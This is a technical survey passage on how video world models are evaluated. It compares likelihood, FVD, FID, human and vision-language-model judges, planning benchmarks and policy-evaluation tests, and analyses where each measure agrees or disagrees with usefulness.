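Revontuli came first in both tracks and Duke came second in both, but each team entered a different model in each track. Revontuli used a large pretrained video generator for sampling and a transformer trained from scratch for compression. Duke used a diffusion model with 466 million parameters for sampling and a convolutional network with 72 million for compression. The matching ranks may therefore reflect the teams' skill and computing power rather than agreement between the measures. Neither team reports a likelihood for its sampling model or a PSNR for frames decoded from its compression model, so the leaderboard can't show whether a model with better likelihood generates better video.

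It also gives little information about coherence. Liu and colleagues describe objects disappearing during long generations as a common failure of their sampling model, which won the first round. 1X had listed the same fault in its own model when it launched the challenge.

There seems to have been no 1X round in 2026, and the leaderboards of the two 2025 rounds cover only compression and sampling. 1X has meanwhile used its own world model to evaluate policies, as Ho, Monas and colleagues describe in *1X World Model*. Other organisers have moved towards testing world models in use. The robot maker AgiBot ran a 2026 competition with a world-model track. According to The Robot Report, the competition as a whole combined automated online scoring with a final on real robots in Vienna. WorldArena, a 2026 challenge launched by several Chinese universities, evaluates both how world models perceive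 the world and what they can be used for, according to the Beijing government's *Beijing's Embodied World Model for Humanoid Robots Tops Industrial Data Engine Leaderboard* (2026). One WorldArena track ranks models as sources of data.

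## Human judgement: testing the measures of rollout quality

PSNR rewards blur, as the 1X contest showed, but most published disagreements between likelihood and rollout quality are based on FVD. These disagreements are evidence against likelihood only if FVD ranks videos roughly as a careful viewer would. Several groups have tested whether it does, with mixed results.

### The original tests of FVD

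Unterthiner and colleagues first tested whether FVD rises when real videos are damaged. They damaged individual frames in four ways: a black rectangle, blur, Gaussian noise, and random black and white pixels. In four other tests they left the frames intact but disrupted their sequence, by swapping neighbouring frames, swapping distant ones, interleaving several videos, or switching to another video partway through. FVD detected all eight kinds of damage to some degree. They also used these results to choose which layer of the network to use for FVD, so the check was not fully independent.

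They then compared FVD with human ratings. They trained more than 3,000 models on the BAIR robot footage, each of which continued two real frames with 14 of its own. From these they picked groups of ten. Some groups had nearly identical scores on one measure, and others had widely spread scores. Raters watched videos from two models and said which looked better, or that they could not tell. The table shows how often each measure agreed with the raters, and how often two raters agreed with each other:

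| Models in the group have | FVD | SSIM | PSNR | Two raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the same FVD | – | 52% | 56% | 79% |
| the same SSIM | 75% | – | 21% | 78% |
| the same PSNR | 81% | 45% | – | 84% |
| widely spread FVD | 72% | 62% | 54% | 83% |
| widely spread SSIM | 58% | 51% | 37% | 70% |
| widely spread PSNR | 64% | 46% | 45% | 73% |

FVD agreed with human raters more often than PSNR and SSIM did wherever all three were compared, even in groups of models selected to differ in PSNR or SSIM. The test also gave PSNR and SSIM an advantage, since each model had 100 attempts at every clip and only its best PSNR or SSIM counted. But FVD agreed with the raters less often than the raters agreed with each other.

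When two models' FVD scores differed by less than 50 points, raters agreed with FVD about as often as chance would predict. Agreement rose quickly at larger differences. The 50-point threshold is a useful rule of thumb, but it comes from 16-frame clips of one robot arm and from 2018 models.

### Distorting frames and motion separately

Generated videos rarely contain frames in the wrong order or from another film, so *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance* uses distortions closer to the faults of real generators. It compares two sets of real videos that were warped or blurred. In one set, every frame of a clip had the same distortion, so the picture looked wrong but moved smoothly. In the other, each frame had a new distortion of the same strength, which made the picture flicker and wobble. The FID of the two sets differed by at most about 1%, so the individual frames were equally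 bad and any extra FVD had to come from the motion.

The increase in FVD from steady to flickering distortion was small. On Kinetics, FVD rose 16%, from 997 with the steady distortion to 1,156 with the flickering one. On the other five datasets, the increase ranged from 4% for videos of faces to 36% for time-lapse videos of the sky. In a further example, the researchers made the flickering distortion slightly milder than the steady one. The flickering set then had the better FVD (311 against 317), although the researchers expect most people to choose the steady set.

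Nobody knows how much FVD should rise when a video flickers, so a small rise does not prove much by itself. A second experiment gives stronger evidence against FVD. The researchers generated 16,384 videos, replaced each with its first frame repeated 16 times, and searched for a set of 2,048 of these stills with a low FVD, where lower is better. For DIGAN, a model of sky videos, random stills scored 231 and the selected stills scored 116, which was better than the 157 scored by the model's ordinary moving samples.

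FVD is still somewhat sensitive to motion. On videos of human actions, the selected stills from the same model scored 716, which is worse than the 562 its moving videos scored.

FVD is less reliable for longer clips. One version of the StyleGAN-V model produced skies whose motion collapsed into a repeating pattern, yet over 128 frames it had a better FVD than the normal version (173 against 191). *Generating Long Videos of Dynamic Scenes* (2022) also found that FVD hardly responds to unrealistic repetition, and recommends it mainly for comparing slightly different versions of one design. It adds that small implementation details, even image compression settings, can change the score, so results from different papers may not be comparable.

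The likely cause is I3D, the action-recognition network behind FVD. One frame is often enough to identify the action in a clip. If "playing saxophone" is the only category with a saxophone in it, the network can classify the clip without using the musician's movements. The proposed replacement is VideoMAE-v2, which was trained mostly by filling in hidden parts of unlabelled videos. With its features, selecting among stills lowered the score by only 5% to 13%, compared with 32% to 55% for I3D. The collapsed skies scored 617 with these features, and the normal ones scored 333.

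The new version is clearly more sensitive to motion. Whether it agrees better with people in general is less certain, because the evidence is two case studies rather than a rating study like the one from 2018.

### Better samples, worse distance

A Fréchet distance can also get worse when every sample gets better. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, explain how by splitting the distance into parts. FID and FVD measure the cheapest way of moving the Gaussian for the real features onto the one for the generated features. If this move takes a real feature vector $x$ to $T(x)$, the part of the distance that lies along a direction $w$ of unit length is

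$$\mathrm{FD}(w)=\mathbb{E}\left[\big(w^\top(x-T(x))\big)^2\right]$$

For any full set of perpendicular directions, the parts add up to the whole distance.

They applied this to Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, using the everyday photographs in the COCO dataset as the reference. Raising the number of denoising steps from 15 to 50 improved ImageReward, an automatic score for single images, but worsened FID. Stronger guidance, which makes pictures match their prompts better, had the same effect. About two thirds of the FID increase from adding steps lay along a single direction out of 2,048. That direction runs from cluttered scenes to simple pictures of one subject.

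COCO photographs tend to be cluttered, and the extra steps made the generated pictures simpler. Along this direction, the gap between the photographs' average and the generated pictures' average grew from 0.58 to 0.69 standard deviations. FID depends on the square of this gap, so the gap's contribution to FID grew by about 40% if the spreads stayed the same. With other reference sets, the extra steps can lower FID instead.

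FID correctly reflected that the generated pictures had moved further from COCO, but a single number can't distinguish a change of subject matter from a loss of quality. FVD has the same weakness. A sampler that made each rollout cleaner but the scenes emptier could worsen FVD, and the emptier scenes might or might not make the rollouts less useful for planning.

Lee and Kim also recreated the steady and flickering distortions to see which feature directions contribute most to FVD. They found the ten directions most affected by the distortion itself and the ten most affected by the added flicker, two groups that can overlap. For blurred clips with flicker, 66% of the distance in I3D features lay along the first group and 27% along the second. With VideoMAE-v2 features, the shares were 18% and 61%. For videos from ModelScope, a real text-to-video generator, the shares were 29% and 15% with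 I3D and about 10% each with VideoMAE-v2. The bias therefore also appears outside artificial distortions, but much of ModelScope's distance comes from something other than distortion or flicker of these kinds.

### A driving model that people preferred

Rahimi, Gerard and colleagues (2026), in *MAD*, compared FVD with the opinions of specialists. They adapted LTX, a general video generator, to driving scenes. Their model first generates a moving sketch of the cars, pedestrians and lane lines, then turns the sketch into realistic video. As a control, they fine-tuned LTX directly on driving footage with the same amount of computation. These are the scores on 5,000 generated videos per model:

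| Size | Model | FID | FVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | Original LTX | 4.06 | 64.4 |
| | Fine-tuned directly | 2.66 | 67.2 |
| | With the sketch stage | 3.72 | 92.8 |
| 13 billion parameters | Original LTX | 2.21 | 56.2 |
| | Fine-tuned directly | 1.94 | 69.6 |
| | With the sketch stage | 2.39 | 59.6 |

The raters were computer-vision researchers who specialise in autonomous driving. They preferred the model with the sketch stage to the directly fine-tuned one at both sizes, by 29 to 16 and by 33 to 15. FID ranks the directly fine-tuned model as better at both sizes, while FVD does so only at the smaller size.

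Rahimi and colleagues conclude that neither measure reliably follows human preference in this field. That seems right for FID, but the evidence against FVD here comes from one comparison. If the preferences are independent votes, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 29 to 16 about 7% of the time.

### What raters miss

People are good at picking the more realistic video in a forced-choice test, but their answers to more specific questions may reflect the same overall impression. Rahimi and colleagues asked raters separately about general quality, motion and visual quality, and told them to look for collisions and for cars that stop without reason. The three sets of answers were strongly correlated. Either the better model was better in all three respects, or raters found it hard to judge them separately.

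Judging whether a video follows its actions is harder, because the rater has to know the actions and what effect they should have had. In the *Rocket League* study, Hu and colleagues took the opening frame of one recording and applied the key presses from another. Raters compared the resulting clips with the recording that supplied the key presses and chose the clip that followed the key presses more faithfully.

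They also built an automatic version of this test. A network takes 0.4 seconds of video and detects which of nine keys the player is pressing. The action recoverability ratio is the network's accuracy on generated video divided by its accuracy on real video that has passed through the same compression. A ratio of 1 means that the actions are as easy to recognise in the generated video as in the compressed real video. Ranking the models by this ratio gave almost the same order as the raters' judgements, with a rank correlation of 0.93.

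The ratio can contradict FVD. Of two models that Hu and colleagues trained directly on pixels, the one with the better FVD (961 against 1,456) had the worse ratio (0.49 against 0.61). Both were poor models, so this is an extreme case. In their better models, FID stopped improving fairly early in training while the ratio kept rising, so a developer who relied on FID would have stopped too soon. More training data also improved the ratio without changing FID. However, the ratio requires a record of the key presses and doesn't test whether the ball bounces correctly after a car hits it.

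Raters who see one video per model also can't detect missing variety. In Teleport, a model that always sends the agent to the upper exit would fool them as often as a perfect model. In the driving study, Rahimi and colleagues generated six futures from each of 1,500 openings and measured how far apart the car's paths were. For the larger models, the average distance was 101 centimetres with the original LTX and with the sketch stage, but 63 centimetres with direct fine-tuning. Because the fine-tuned model's paths varied less, the closest of its six was off by 5.8 metres on average, compared with 3.6 metres for the model with the sketch stage.

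Tests can miss rare failures for a similar reason. If 1% of a model's rollouts break, a test of 100 rollouts has a 37% chance of including no broken ones. Failures that take a minute to develop won't appear in five-second clips.

### Vision-language models as judges

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use ratings from a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. Early attempts without special training went badly. In *Adapting Vision-Language Models for Evaluating World Models*, Hendriksen, Rashid and colleagues (2025) asked several small models which action or character appeared in clips from the video game *Bleeding Edge*. The best untuned model scored 30% on actions and 17% on characters. These scores may be low partly because they depended on how closely the wording of each answer matched the reference answer.

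They then tuned one of the models on about 32,000 clips and tested it on rollouts from a world model of the same game. In the environment used for tuning, human graders scored its answers at 75% for actions and 90% for characters. It did worse on a world model with blurrier output, probably because of the low resolution. This limits its use as a judge, because it is less reliable on the rollouts that most need judging.

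Larger models from 2026 come much closer to human opinion without such tuning:

- *VideoGen-Agent* (2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Pro with the majority of three raters on 600 pairs of videos. They agreed on 92%, but on only 72% where the task required knowledge of a procedure.
- *AxE* (2026), a benchmark of video world models, reports 87% agreement on 578 pairs of events. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement, was 0.72, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.
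- *WorldJen* (2026) asked a judge detailed questions about videos from six generators, and obtained the same ranking of the generators as human raters did.

Ranking six generators is easier than judging single pairs, since mistakes about individual videos average out. *WorldJen* suggests using its judge to choose between checkpoints with similar losses, where loss is least useful to developers.

But a judge model can agree closely with human raters overall and still miss important mistakes. *UniVBench* (2026) describes a video of someone slicing a cucumber. The judge model flagged the skin as too smooth and lacking the white dots in the reference picture. Human raters noticed that the knife was cutting in a direction that did not match the slices on the board, which is a far more important fault for a world model.

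Mistakes like this are more likely when a judge has to assess a long video all at once. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *WorldReward* that a wrong turn lasting a few frames gets lost in the overall impression. Their judge splits a pair of videos into chunks of four actions, compares the start, middle and end of each action, and picks the video that wins more chunks. On 760 pairs labelled by people, it agreed with the human labels more often than GPT-5.5 did, by 3.4 percentage points for following actions, 1.5 for appearance and 3.6 for motion. The drawback is that a video in which a cup vanishes during one chunk still wins if it looks slightly better in the other nine.

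The human labels also depend on someone's choice of which qualities matter most. *WorldReasonBench* (2026) tests judges against ratings by 15 trained annotators, and combines the annotators' scores for reasoning, consistency and beauty with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. A video with 3 out of 5 for reasoning and 5 for the rest gets 4.2, while one with 5 for reasoning and 3 for the rest gets 3.8. A judge that agreed perfectly with this benchmark would rank the better-looking video above the one that got the events right.

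A judge that imitates human ratings of individual videos will also miss what the raters miss, including a lack of variety across videos. Once developers train a generator to score well with a judge, as *VideoGen-Agent* does with Gemini, they need new human ratings to check whether the videos improved.

### Rereading the disagreements with likelihood

No single measure covers everything people want from a rollout. The evidence supports roughly this division:

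| Property | Measure to trust most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Frames look right | FVD or FID, if the difference is large | Also changes with the subject matter |
| Motion is plausible | Human raters, or FVD with VideoMAE-v2 features | Short clips; few human checks of the new features |
| Objects persist | Raters or a judge model asked about the particular object | A brief failure is easy to miss |
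| Actions have their effects | Action recoverability, or raters who see a reference | Requires recorded actions |
| Futures are varied | The spread of several rollouts from one opening | A wide spread can also come from errors |

The 50-point rule weakens several published comparisons. On Kinetics, where the large model with the better likelihood had the worse FVD, the gap was 37 points. The rule comes from robot footage, but *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance* found that the same distortion produces larger FVDs on videos like those in Kinetics, so a 37-point gap there may be even harder to see. The remaining evidence is the colour explosions, which spoil individual frames, and FVD detects that kind of fault best.

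On BAIR, the four models of Weissenborn and colleagues are within 17 points of each other, and VideoFlow leads SV2P by 12 at normal temperature. A viewer might not notice either difference, so the perfect agreement between likelihood and FVD on BAIR is no more convincing than a small disagreement would be. The gap of nearly 800 points between teacher forcing and diffusion forcing in *Rocket League*, however, is far too large to dismiss in this way.

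FVD's bias also affects the evidence for likelihood. Pearce and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between loss and FVD, but this mainly shows that models with lower loss generate better-looking frames. It is much weaker evidence that objects persist or actions have the right effects. Similarly, the large improvement in VideoFlow's FVD at a lower temperature may have come mostly from the cleaner background.

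## Tests by use: world models for planning and policy evaluation

FVD mostly measures how frames look, but a robot needs its world model to predict the effects of its actions. Using the model for planning or policy evaluation tests this directly. In planning, a program searches for good actions inside the model and the robot carries them out. In policy evaluation, a finished control policy runs inside the model, and the tester checks whether the policy's success there predicts its success outside the model.

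### Planning with a video model

Tian, Finn and Wu (2023), in *A Control-Centric Benchmark for Video Prediction*, standardised the planning test in a benchmark called VP2. Its simulated robots do 11 kinds of job, such as pushing a block or opening a slide, and each job comes with a picture of the finished scene. At every time step:

1. The planner samples a batch of candidate action sequences.
2. The world model takes the last two frames and predicts the ten frames that would follow each candidate.
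3. A cost function measures how far the predicted frames are from the goal picture, and the planner samples new candidates close to the best ones.
4. The robot carries out only the first action of the best sequence. The planner then starts again from a new camera frame.

The planner restarts from a real frame every time, so errors can build up over at most ten frames. The model's score is the share of tasks completed. A low score might be due to the planner rather than the model, so Tian and colleagues also run the planner with the true simulator to measure how well a perfect model would do.

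### Objective mismatch

The best-known comparison of likelihood with planning success predates VP2 and uses robot states instead of video. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, studied two simulated tasks: cartpole, where a moving cart balances a pole, and half cheetah, where a simple two-legged robot runs. They trained 1,000 models for the first and 2,400 for the second by one-step maximum likelihood. For each model, they measured the average reward over ten trials of planning with it, and its log-likelihood on three kinds of data. The correlations between likelihood and reward were:

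| Data used to compute the likelihood | Cartpole | Half cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Expert runs | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| Runs by the planner itself | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| States from the whole range of possibilities | −0.06 | 0.19 |

Even the highest correlation, 0.59, leaves about 65% of the variation in reward unexplained. No kind of data works well for both tasks.

Lambert and colleagues use the term objective mismatch for the problem that a model is trained to maximise likelihood but used to obtain reward. Likelihood counts every recorded transition equally, whereas planning depends on accuracy along the path that the task follows. A cartpole model that is wrong about a pole swinging wildly will score a lower likelihood on data that includes such swings, but it loses no reward if the planner keeps the pole from swinging. A small error at a critical moment can barely lower the likelihood but greatly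 reduce the reward.

They showed this by altering a good cartpole model, which earned a reward of 176 out of a possible maximum of about 180. They changed only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, and searched for changes that lowered the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98 while the likelihood rose slightly. Like the 99% static mixture, this proves that a model can have good likelihood and still give bad results, but not that ordinary training produces such models.

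Some of the mismatch also came from how Lambert and colleagues computed likelihood. When they scored stretches of whole trajectories instead of shuffled single transitions, the correlation with reward improved, though only slightly on cartpole. Giving more weight to transitions near the best path helped when training data were scarce, but it requires knowing the best path in advance. The same problem appeared more recently with Singh's walking robot, where simulators with better predictions produced policies that could not walk.

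### Video scores and planning success

VP2 asks the equivalent question about video scores. Tian and colleagues trained two video models, FitVid and SVG′, with three losses each: squared pixel error alone, the same with LPIPS added, and the same with ten times as much LPIPS. These are the results for two of the jobs:

| Model and loss | Push block off table: FVD | Success | Open slide: FVD | Success |
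|---|---|---|---|---|
| FitVid, squared error | 20.5 | 50% | 15.1 | 38% |
| FitVid, LPIPS added | 9.8 | 75% | 10.2 | 36% |
| FitVid, ten times the LPIPS | 7.3 | 83% | 9.8 | 13% |
| SVG′, squared error | 18.3 | 47% | 22.5 | 58% |
| SVG′, LPIPS added | 11.0 | 68% | 4.9 | 10% |
| SVG′, ten times the LPIPS | 18.9 | 20% | 22.6 | 10% |

On the first task, models with better FVD tend to succeed more often (a rank correlation of 0.83). On the second, the correlation is about −0.3, and the model with by far the best FVD opens the slide only 10% of the time. Tian and colleagues explain that this can happen when a model generates a crisp video in which the slide moves on its own. A planner using such a model will predict that almost any action works.

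The results for the second job warrant caution, partly because all the FVD differences in the table are under 20 points, and in the original tests of FVD, raters could not reliably see differences of less than 50. A flaw in the benchmark may also have contributed. In *iVideoGPT* (2024), a later token-based model matched the best earlier model on average but did poorly at opening the slide, which the paper attributes partly to the benchmark's imperfect reward for that job. Tian and colleagues describe their comparison as narrow, and VP2 covers only short, simulated tasks.

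Larger models were not clearly better at planning in VP2, and the benefit of more training data levelled off quickly. Tian and colleagues suspect that the training actions, which came from a simple script, were too similar. The diffusion model they tested planned well but was slow. It took 220 seconds to predict the outcomes of 200 candidate action sequences, compared with 5.6 seconds for FitVid, and a planner has to repeat this at every step.

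*World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested much stronger video generators on four kinds of task, including finding a place from a photograph and manipulating objects. An agent proposes several plans, the world model generates a video of each, and the agent compares the videos before acting. This method improved results on all four kinds of task. In a task where the agent moves around to identify a partly hidden object, accuracy rose from 50% without a world model to 65% with the best commercial generator.

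Bigger generators were not necessarily more useful. In the same task, models with 1.5 billion and 13 billion parameters both reached 57.7%. Zhang and colleagues found that further training on recorded actions and their results helped more than switching to a better generator, and that visual quality mattered less than controllability. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) defines controllability as how closely a rollout matches the true outcome of the same actions, measured with LPIPS. By that definition, controllability is also a measure of rollout quality, but one that depends on the actions. Hou and colleagues similarly conclude in their survey that consistency with the actions is much stronger evidence of usefulness for control than a plausible picture, which is weak evidence.

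### Running a policy inside the model

Policy evaluation is the use that 1X had in mind for its third contest. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaWorld-1*, describe the usual procedure:

1. The tester runs several policies on a real robot, and records the opening frame and outcome of every attempt.
2. The world model receives the opening frame of an attempt that was not in its training data, and the policy chooses its first actions from that frame.
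3. The world model generates what happens next, the policy reacts to the generated frames, and the two alternate until the task is over.
4. A person or a vision-language model watches the video and decides whether the task succeeded.
5. The tester compares each policy's success rate inside the model with its real one.

The last step usually relies on two numbers. One is the Pearson correlation between the two sets of success rates. The other is the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) uses to check the order of the policies. If policy $i$ has a real success rate $R_i$ and a predicted one $\hat R_i$, then

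$$\mathrm{MMRV}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_j\;|R_i-R_j|\;\mathbf 1\big[(\hat R_i<\hat R_j)\neq(R_i<R_j)\big]$$

where the last factor is 1 if the model puts the pair in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Zero is best. Suppose three policies really succeed 80%, 60% and 50% of the time, and the model predicts 70%, 40% and 45%. It has swapped the last two, whose real rates differ by 0.10, so the MMRV is $(0+0.10+0.10)/3\approx0.07$. The Pearson correlation is 0.88 despite the wrong order.

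Neither number gets worse when a model overestimates or underestimates every policy's success rate. In the Veo study, the model ranked eight policies correctly but predicted success rates lower than the real ones. Bardhan and colleagues found that both Ctrl-World and their improved version of it made tasks look easier than they were. Such errors don't affect a developer's choice between two policies, but they matter a great deal when deciding whether a robot is safe to use.

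### The same model at 0.99 and 0.33

The highest correlations are close to perfect. *WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of robot world models, runs five policies inside each model and compares the results with those from a physics simulator. *BWM* (2026) lists correlations for six models on this test, from 0.483 for Cosmos-Predict 2.5 to 0.986 for Ctrl-World.

But *ProWorld* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared three policies on four tasks with a real robot, and found a correlation of only 0.33 for Ctrl-World and 0.95 for its own model. Besides images, the ProWorld model predicts the positions of the robot's joints, which many policies need as input.

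Several differences could explain the gap. WorldArena fine-tuned Ctrl-World on data from the simulator used in the test, and the five policies it tested are versions of one network trained on 10% to 100% of the same data. The ProWorld test used real robots and a mixture of policies and tasks. The developers of a competing model ran that test, and they had less reason to get good results from Ctrl-World.

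The tests also use very few policies. With five independent policies, a correlation of 0.483 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.7 to 0.96, so the WorldArena test can hardly separate a poor evaluator from a good one. For ProWorld's correlation of 0.95 on 12 pairs of policy and task, the interval is about 0.83 to 0.99, which is too narrow because the pairs share policies and tasks.

Some tests also make the world model's task easier. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for six policies, but its world model replays the actions that each policy took on the real robot. Those actions, which the model does not receive in the usual closed-loop procedure, can reveal the outcome. For example, a robot that has missed a cup will often go back for it, while one that has grasped it will carry it to the box.

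### Models that ignore actions

A world model can make a convincing video while paying little attention to what the robot was told to do. Held-out likelihood may not reveal this, for a reason that follows from the definitions. The most that a model can lose, on average, by ignoring the actions when it predicts frame $t$ is

$$I(x_t;\,a_{\le t}\mid x_{<t})\;\le\;H(a_{\le t}\mid x_{<t})$$

where $I$ is the information that the actions add to the earlier frames, and $H$ is how uncertain the actions are once one has seen those frames. Suppose the earlier frames reveal all the earlier commands, and a human operator closes the gripper over a cup 99% of the time. The command to close it then adds at most 0.08 bits, out of the thousands in a frame. A model that always shows the cup rising would have an almost perfect likelihood on such recordings. Replaying the recorded actions would not expose it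 either, since the recordings contain the same habit. But when a weak policy forgets to close the gripper, the model will show the cup rising anyway.

Wang and colleagues call such errors interaction hallucinations and attribute them to training data in which robots nearly always succeed. They added 71 hours of simulated recordings with varied failures to a training set of about 6,500 hours. The correlation between predicted and real success rose only from 0.93 to 0.95, but the predictions overestimated success by less. On the line fitted to their results, a policy that always fails in reality has a predicted success rate of 18% without the extra data and 11% with it.

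How the actions enter the network also makes a large difference. Ma and colleagues trained versions of one video model and measured how closely the robot arm followed its true path, on a scale where higher is better. A version without any actions scored 0.158. A version that received the actions through cross-attention, a standard way of giving a video generator text, scored 0.162, so the actions had almost no effect. A version that received the intended arm position as a drawn image, stacked with the video input, scored 0.353. *OSCAR* (2026) also found that agreement with real robots depended on the form of the actions, and that a drawing of the robot's skeleton worked best.

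A model's videos can differ between instructions without being correct, so checking that they differ is a poor test for this fault. WorldArena makes this check with a score called action following. Ctrl-World gets one of the lowest values (0.021) despite having the most accurate arm movements of all 14 models.

### Which scores predict a good evaluator

Ma and colleagues tried to find automatic scores that identify good policy evaluators. They collected 324,000 short rollout segments from models that over 100 teams had entered in a competition, and joined them into complete attempts of 20 to 30 segments each. That makes roughly 11,000 to 16,000 attempts. Human annotators gave each attempt a World Model as Evaluator Score (WMES) from 0 to 3, and Ma and colleagues correlated this with automatic scores across the entries:

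| Automatic score | Correlation with WMES |
|---|---|
| Subject consistency (objects keep their appearance) | 0.88 |
| Perspective | 0.86 |
| Instruction following | 0.84 |
| Interaction quality, judged by a vision-language model | −0.11 |
| Photometric consistency (textures stay stable) | −0.42 |
| Background consistency | −0.45 |

They conclude that visual and geometric fidelity best predict a good evaluator. However, the WMES already contains visual fidelity. An attempt gets 2 points if the model predicts the right outcome and 1 more if the video is of high quality:

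$$\mathrm{WMES}=2\times\text{correct outcome}+1\times\text{high fidelity}$$

Suppose that accuracy and fidelity are unrelated and vary equally across the entries. A score that measured fidelity perfectly but carried no information about outcomes would still correlate with the WMES at $1/\sqrt5\approx0.45$. If fidelity varied four times as much as accuracy, the correlation would be 0.89. The high figures in the table could therefore come largely from the way annotators awarded points. Correlating the scores with the outcome alone would show whether they do.

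The negative correlations are more interesting because they can't have come about in this way. Ma and colleagues explain them with the example of a model that outputs a still picture, which keeps the background and textures perfectly stable but ignores every action. This is probably only part of the explanation. Both scores include a penalty for videos that hardly move, which should catch such a model. Subject consistency has the same penalty and would also favour a still picture, yet it has the highest positive correlation. Another possible reason is that some cameras are attached to the robot's wrists, so the background should change in a faithful video.

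WorldArena reports both video scores and a policy-evaluation result for four models, which allows a rough check. Photometric consistency ranks the models in exactly the reverse order of their correlation with the simulator, in line with the finding of Ma and colleagues. Background consistency does not reverse the order, and its rank correlation is 0.4. Four models are too few to settle anything, but a developer should not choose an evaluator because its video is steady.

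Short clips can also be misleading. In the first eight seconds of a rollout, the generator SVD had a better FID than Cosmos 2.5 (143 against 236). In the next eight, SVD's FID was worse (381 against 254), and it remained much worse for the rest of the 40 seconds. Robot tasks often take that long, so Ma and colleagues recommend testing evaluators over the full length.

### Sixteen video scores and three tasks

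Shang and colleagues averaged 16 video scores into one number for each of 14 models. It had a correlation of 0.825 with human ratings of the videos. They then compared it with how useful the models were:

- As a source of training data, the correlation was 0.600. The best model's videos trained a policy that succeeded 45% of the time on one task and 71% on another, against 77% and 66% for a policy trained on real data.
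- For planning, the correlation was only 0.360. The highest success rates were 20% on the first task and 35% on the second.

The third task, policy evaluation, covered only two models in the original paper. Ctrl-World agreed well with the simulator and Cosmos-Predict 2.5 did not, but both overestimated how often policies succeed.

Shang and colleagues present the drop from 0.825 to 0.360 as strong evidence that attractive videos do not make useful models, but they tested only six models on data generation and planning. With six models, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.360 runs from about −0.6 to 0.9. In their planning test, unlike VP2's, the model generates a single video of the task and a second network works out which actions would produce it, so the task fails if that network is poor, even when the video is perfect.

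### When squared error is a fair test

PSNR and squared error favor blurry predictions when the future is uncertain. In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, which introduces the evaluation method WorldGym, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) argue that this matters little for robots, because the opening frame and the full sequence of actions leave very little uncertainty about the future. They reason that a perfect model would reproduce the recording exactly, so any difference from it is an error.

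This argument is good for the arm itself, whose movements follow closely from its commands, but weaker for the objects it touches. The camera image doesn't show how heavy or slippery a cup is, so several futures are possible once the gripper closes on it, and the objection applies again.

Squared error also gives small objects little weight. An orange that covers 12 × 12 pixels takes up 0.2% of a 256 × 256 frame. If colours run from 0 to 1, its disappearance can add at most 0.0022 to the average squared error. Quevedo and colleagues found that people judged every video with an error below 0.02 to be a good match, so a missing orange might have little effect on whether a video falls below that level. Their model did make an orange disappear, and they name interaction with objects as its main weakness. Across their test videos, squared error correlated only 0.40 with people's judgements of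 whether a video matched the recording, about the same as SSIM (0.39) and LPIPS (0.42).

### Familiar and unfamiliar policies

Quevedo and colleagues also tested whether their world model can judge a policy whose behaviour it has not seen. They took a policy that had supplied some of the training data and added random noise to its actions. The table compares success rates in the world model with those in the simulator it imitates. The top row is an average over the four groups of tasks that they report separately:

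| Policy | Success in the simulator | Success in the world model |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 67% | 42% |
| Noise level 0.1 | 9% | 50% |
| Noise level 0.2 | 6% | 28% |
| Noise level 0.5 | 0% | 12% |

The world model ranks the three noisy policies correctly, and Quevedo and colleagues emphasise that it preserves rankings. But it underrates the original policy and greatly overrates the noisy ones, so it places the policy with a little noise eight points above the original. That gap is within the margin of error. The original policy is actually 58 points better, and a developer relying on this model would have missed that completely.

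*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns in general terms that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new states or exploits a flaw in the model. The noisy policies exposed the problem here because their actions were unlike those in the training data. A test on several versions of one policy, like the five in WorldArena, could easily have missed it.

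## Tests of probabilities: what likelihood catches and single videos hide

A world model can mislead a robot even if none of its videos look wrong. Suppose a ball rolls down a ramp to a symmetrical fork and goes left or right with equal probability. A model that sends it left in every rollout would fool a rater who sees one video, as would the Teleport model that always picks the upper exit. Half of the recordings show the ball going right. If the model gives that outcome one chance in a million, its loss on each of those recordings is about 20 bits. Its average loss over all the recordings is about 10 bits, compared with 1 bit for a model that gives each side a probability of one half.

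So likelihood reveals a mistake that viewers miss when they watch a video, but the effect is small. The average excess of 9 bits comes to 0.00005 bits per dimension on a 15-frame clip of 64 × 64 video, which is too little to show up in a results table.

### From rollouts to frequencies

A more direct test is to run the model many times from the same opening and count the outcomes. *PAWBench* (Pu, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) did this for eleven video generators in 50 scenes, each with one starting picture and one instruction, such as flicking a coin once. In 25 scenes, the correct probabilities follow from symmetry or simple arithmetic. In the other 25, such as a bowling ball hitting pins, one can list the possible outcomes but not their probabilities, so the test checks only how many of those outcomes the model ever produces.

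Each generator made 50 videos per scene. A vision-language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, then labelled the outcome of each video, following instructions written for that scene. The frequencies exclude videos whose ending is unreadable or not among the listed outcomes, such as a ball coming to rest on the divider between two bins. A scene counts only if at least 20 of its 50 videos have a usable label.

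Where the true probabilities are known, the error is the total variation distance between them and the observed frequencies. Pu and colleagues multiply this by 100, so a coin that lands heads in 70% of the videos scores 20, and a coin that always lands heads scores 50. These are the results for five of the generators:

| Generator | Error in frequencies (lower is better) | Scenes that count | Possible outcomes produced | Scenes that count |
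|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 3 Super | 20.5 | 80% | 55% | 92% |
| MiniMax H3 | 24.2 | 68% | 49% | 92% |
| LTX-2.3 | 30.1 | 24% | 72% | 72% |
| Seedance 2 | 30.5 | 100% | 51% | 84% |
| HappyHorse | 43.1 | 92% | 47% | 100% |

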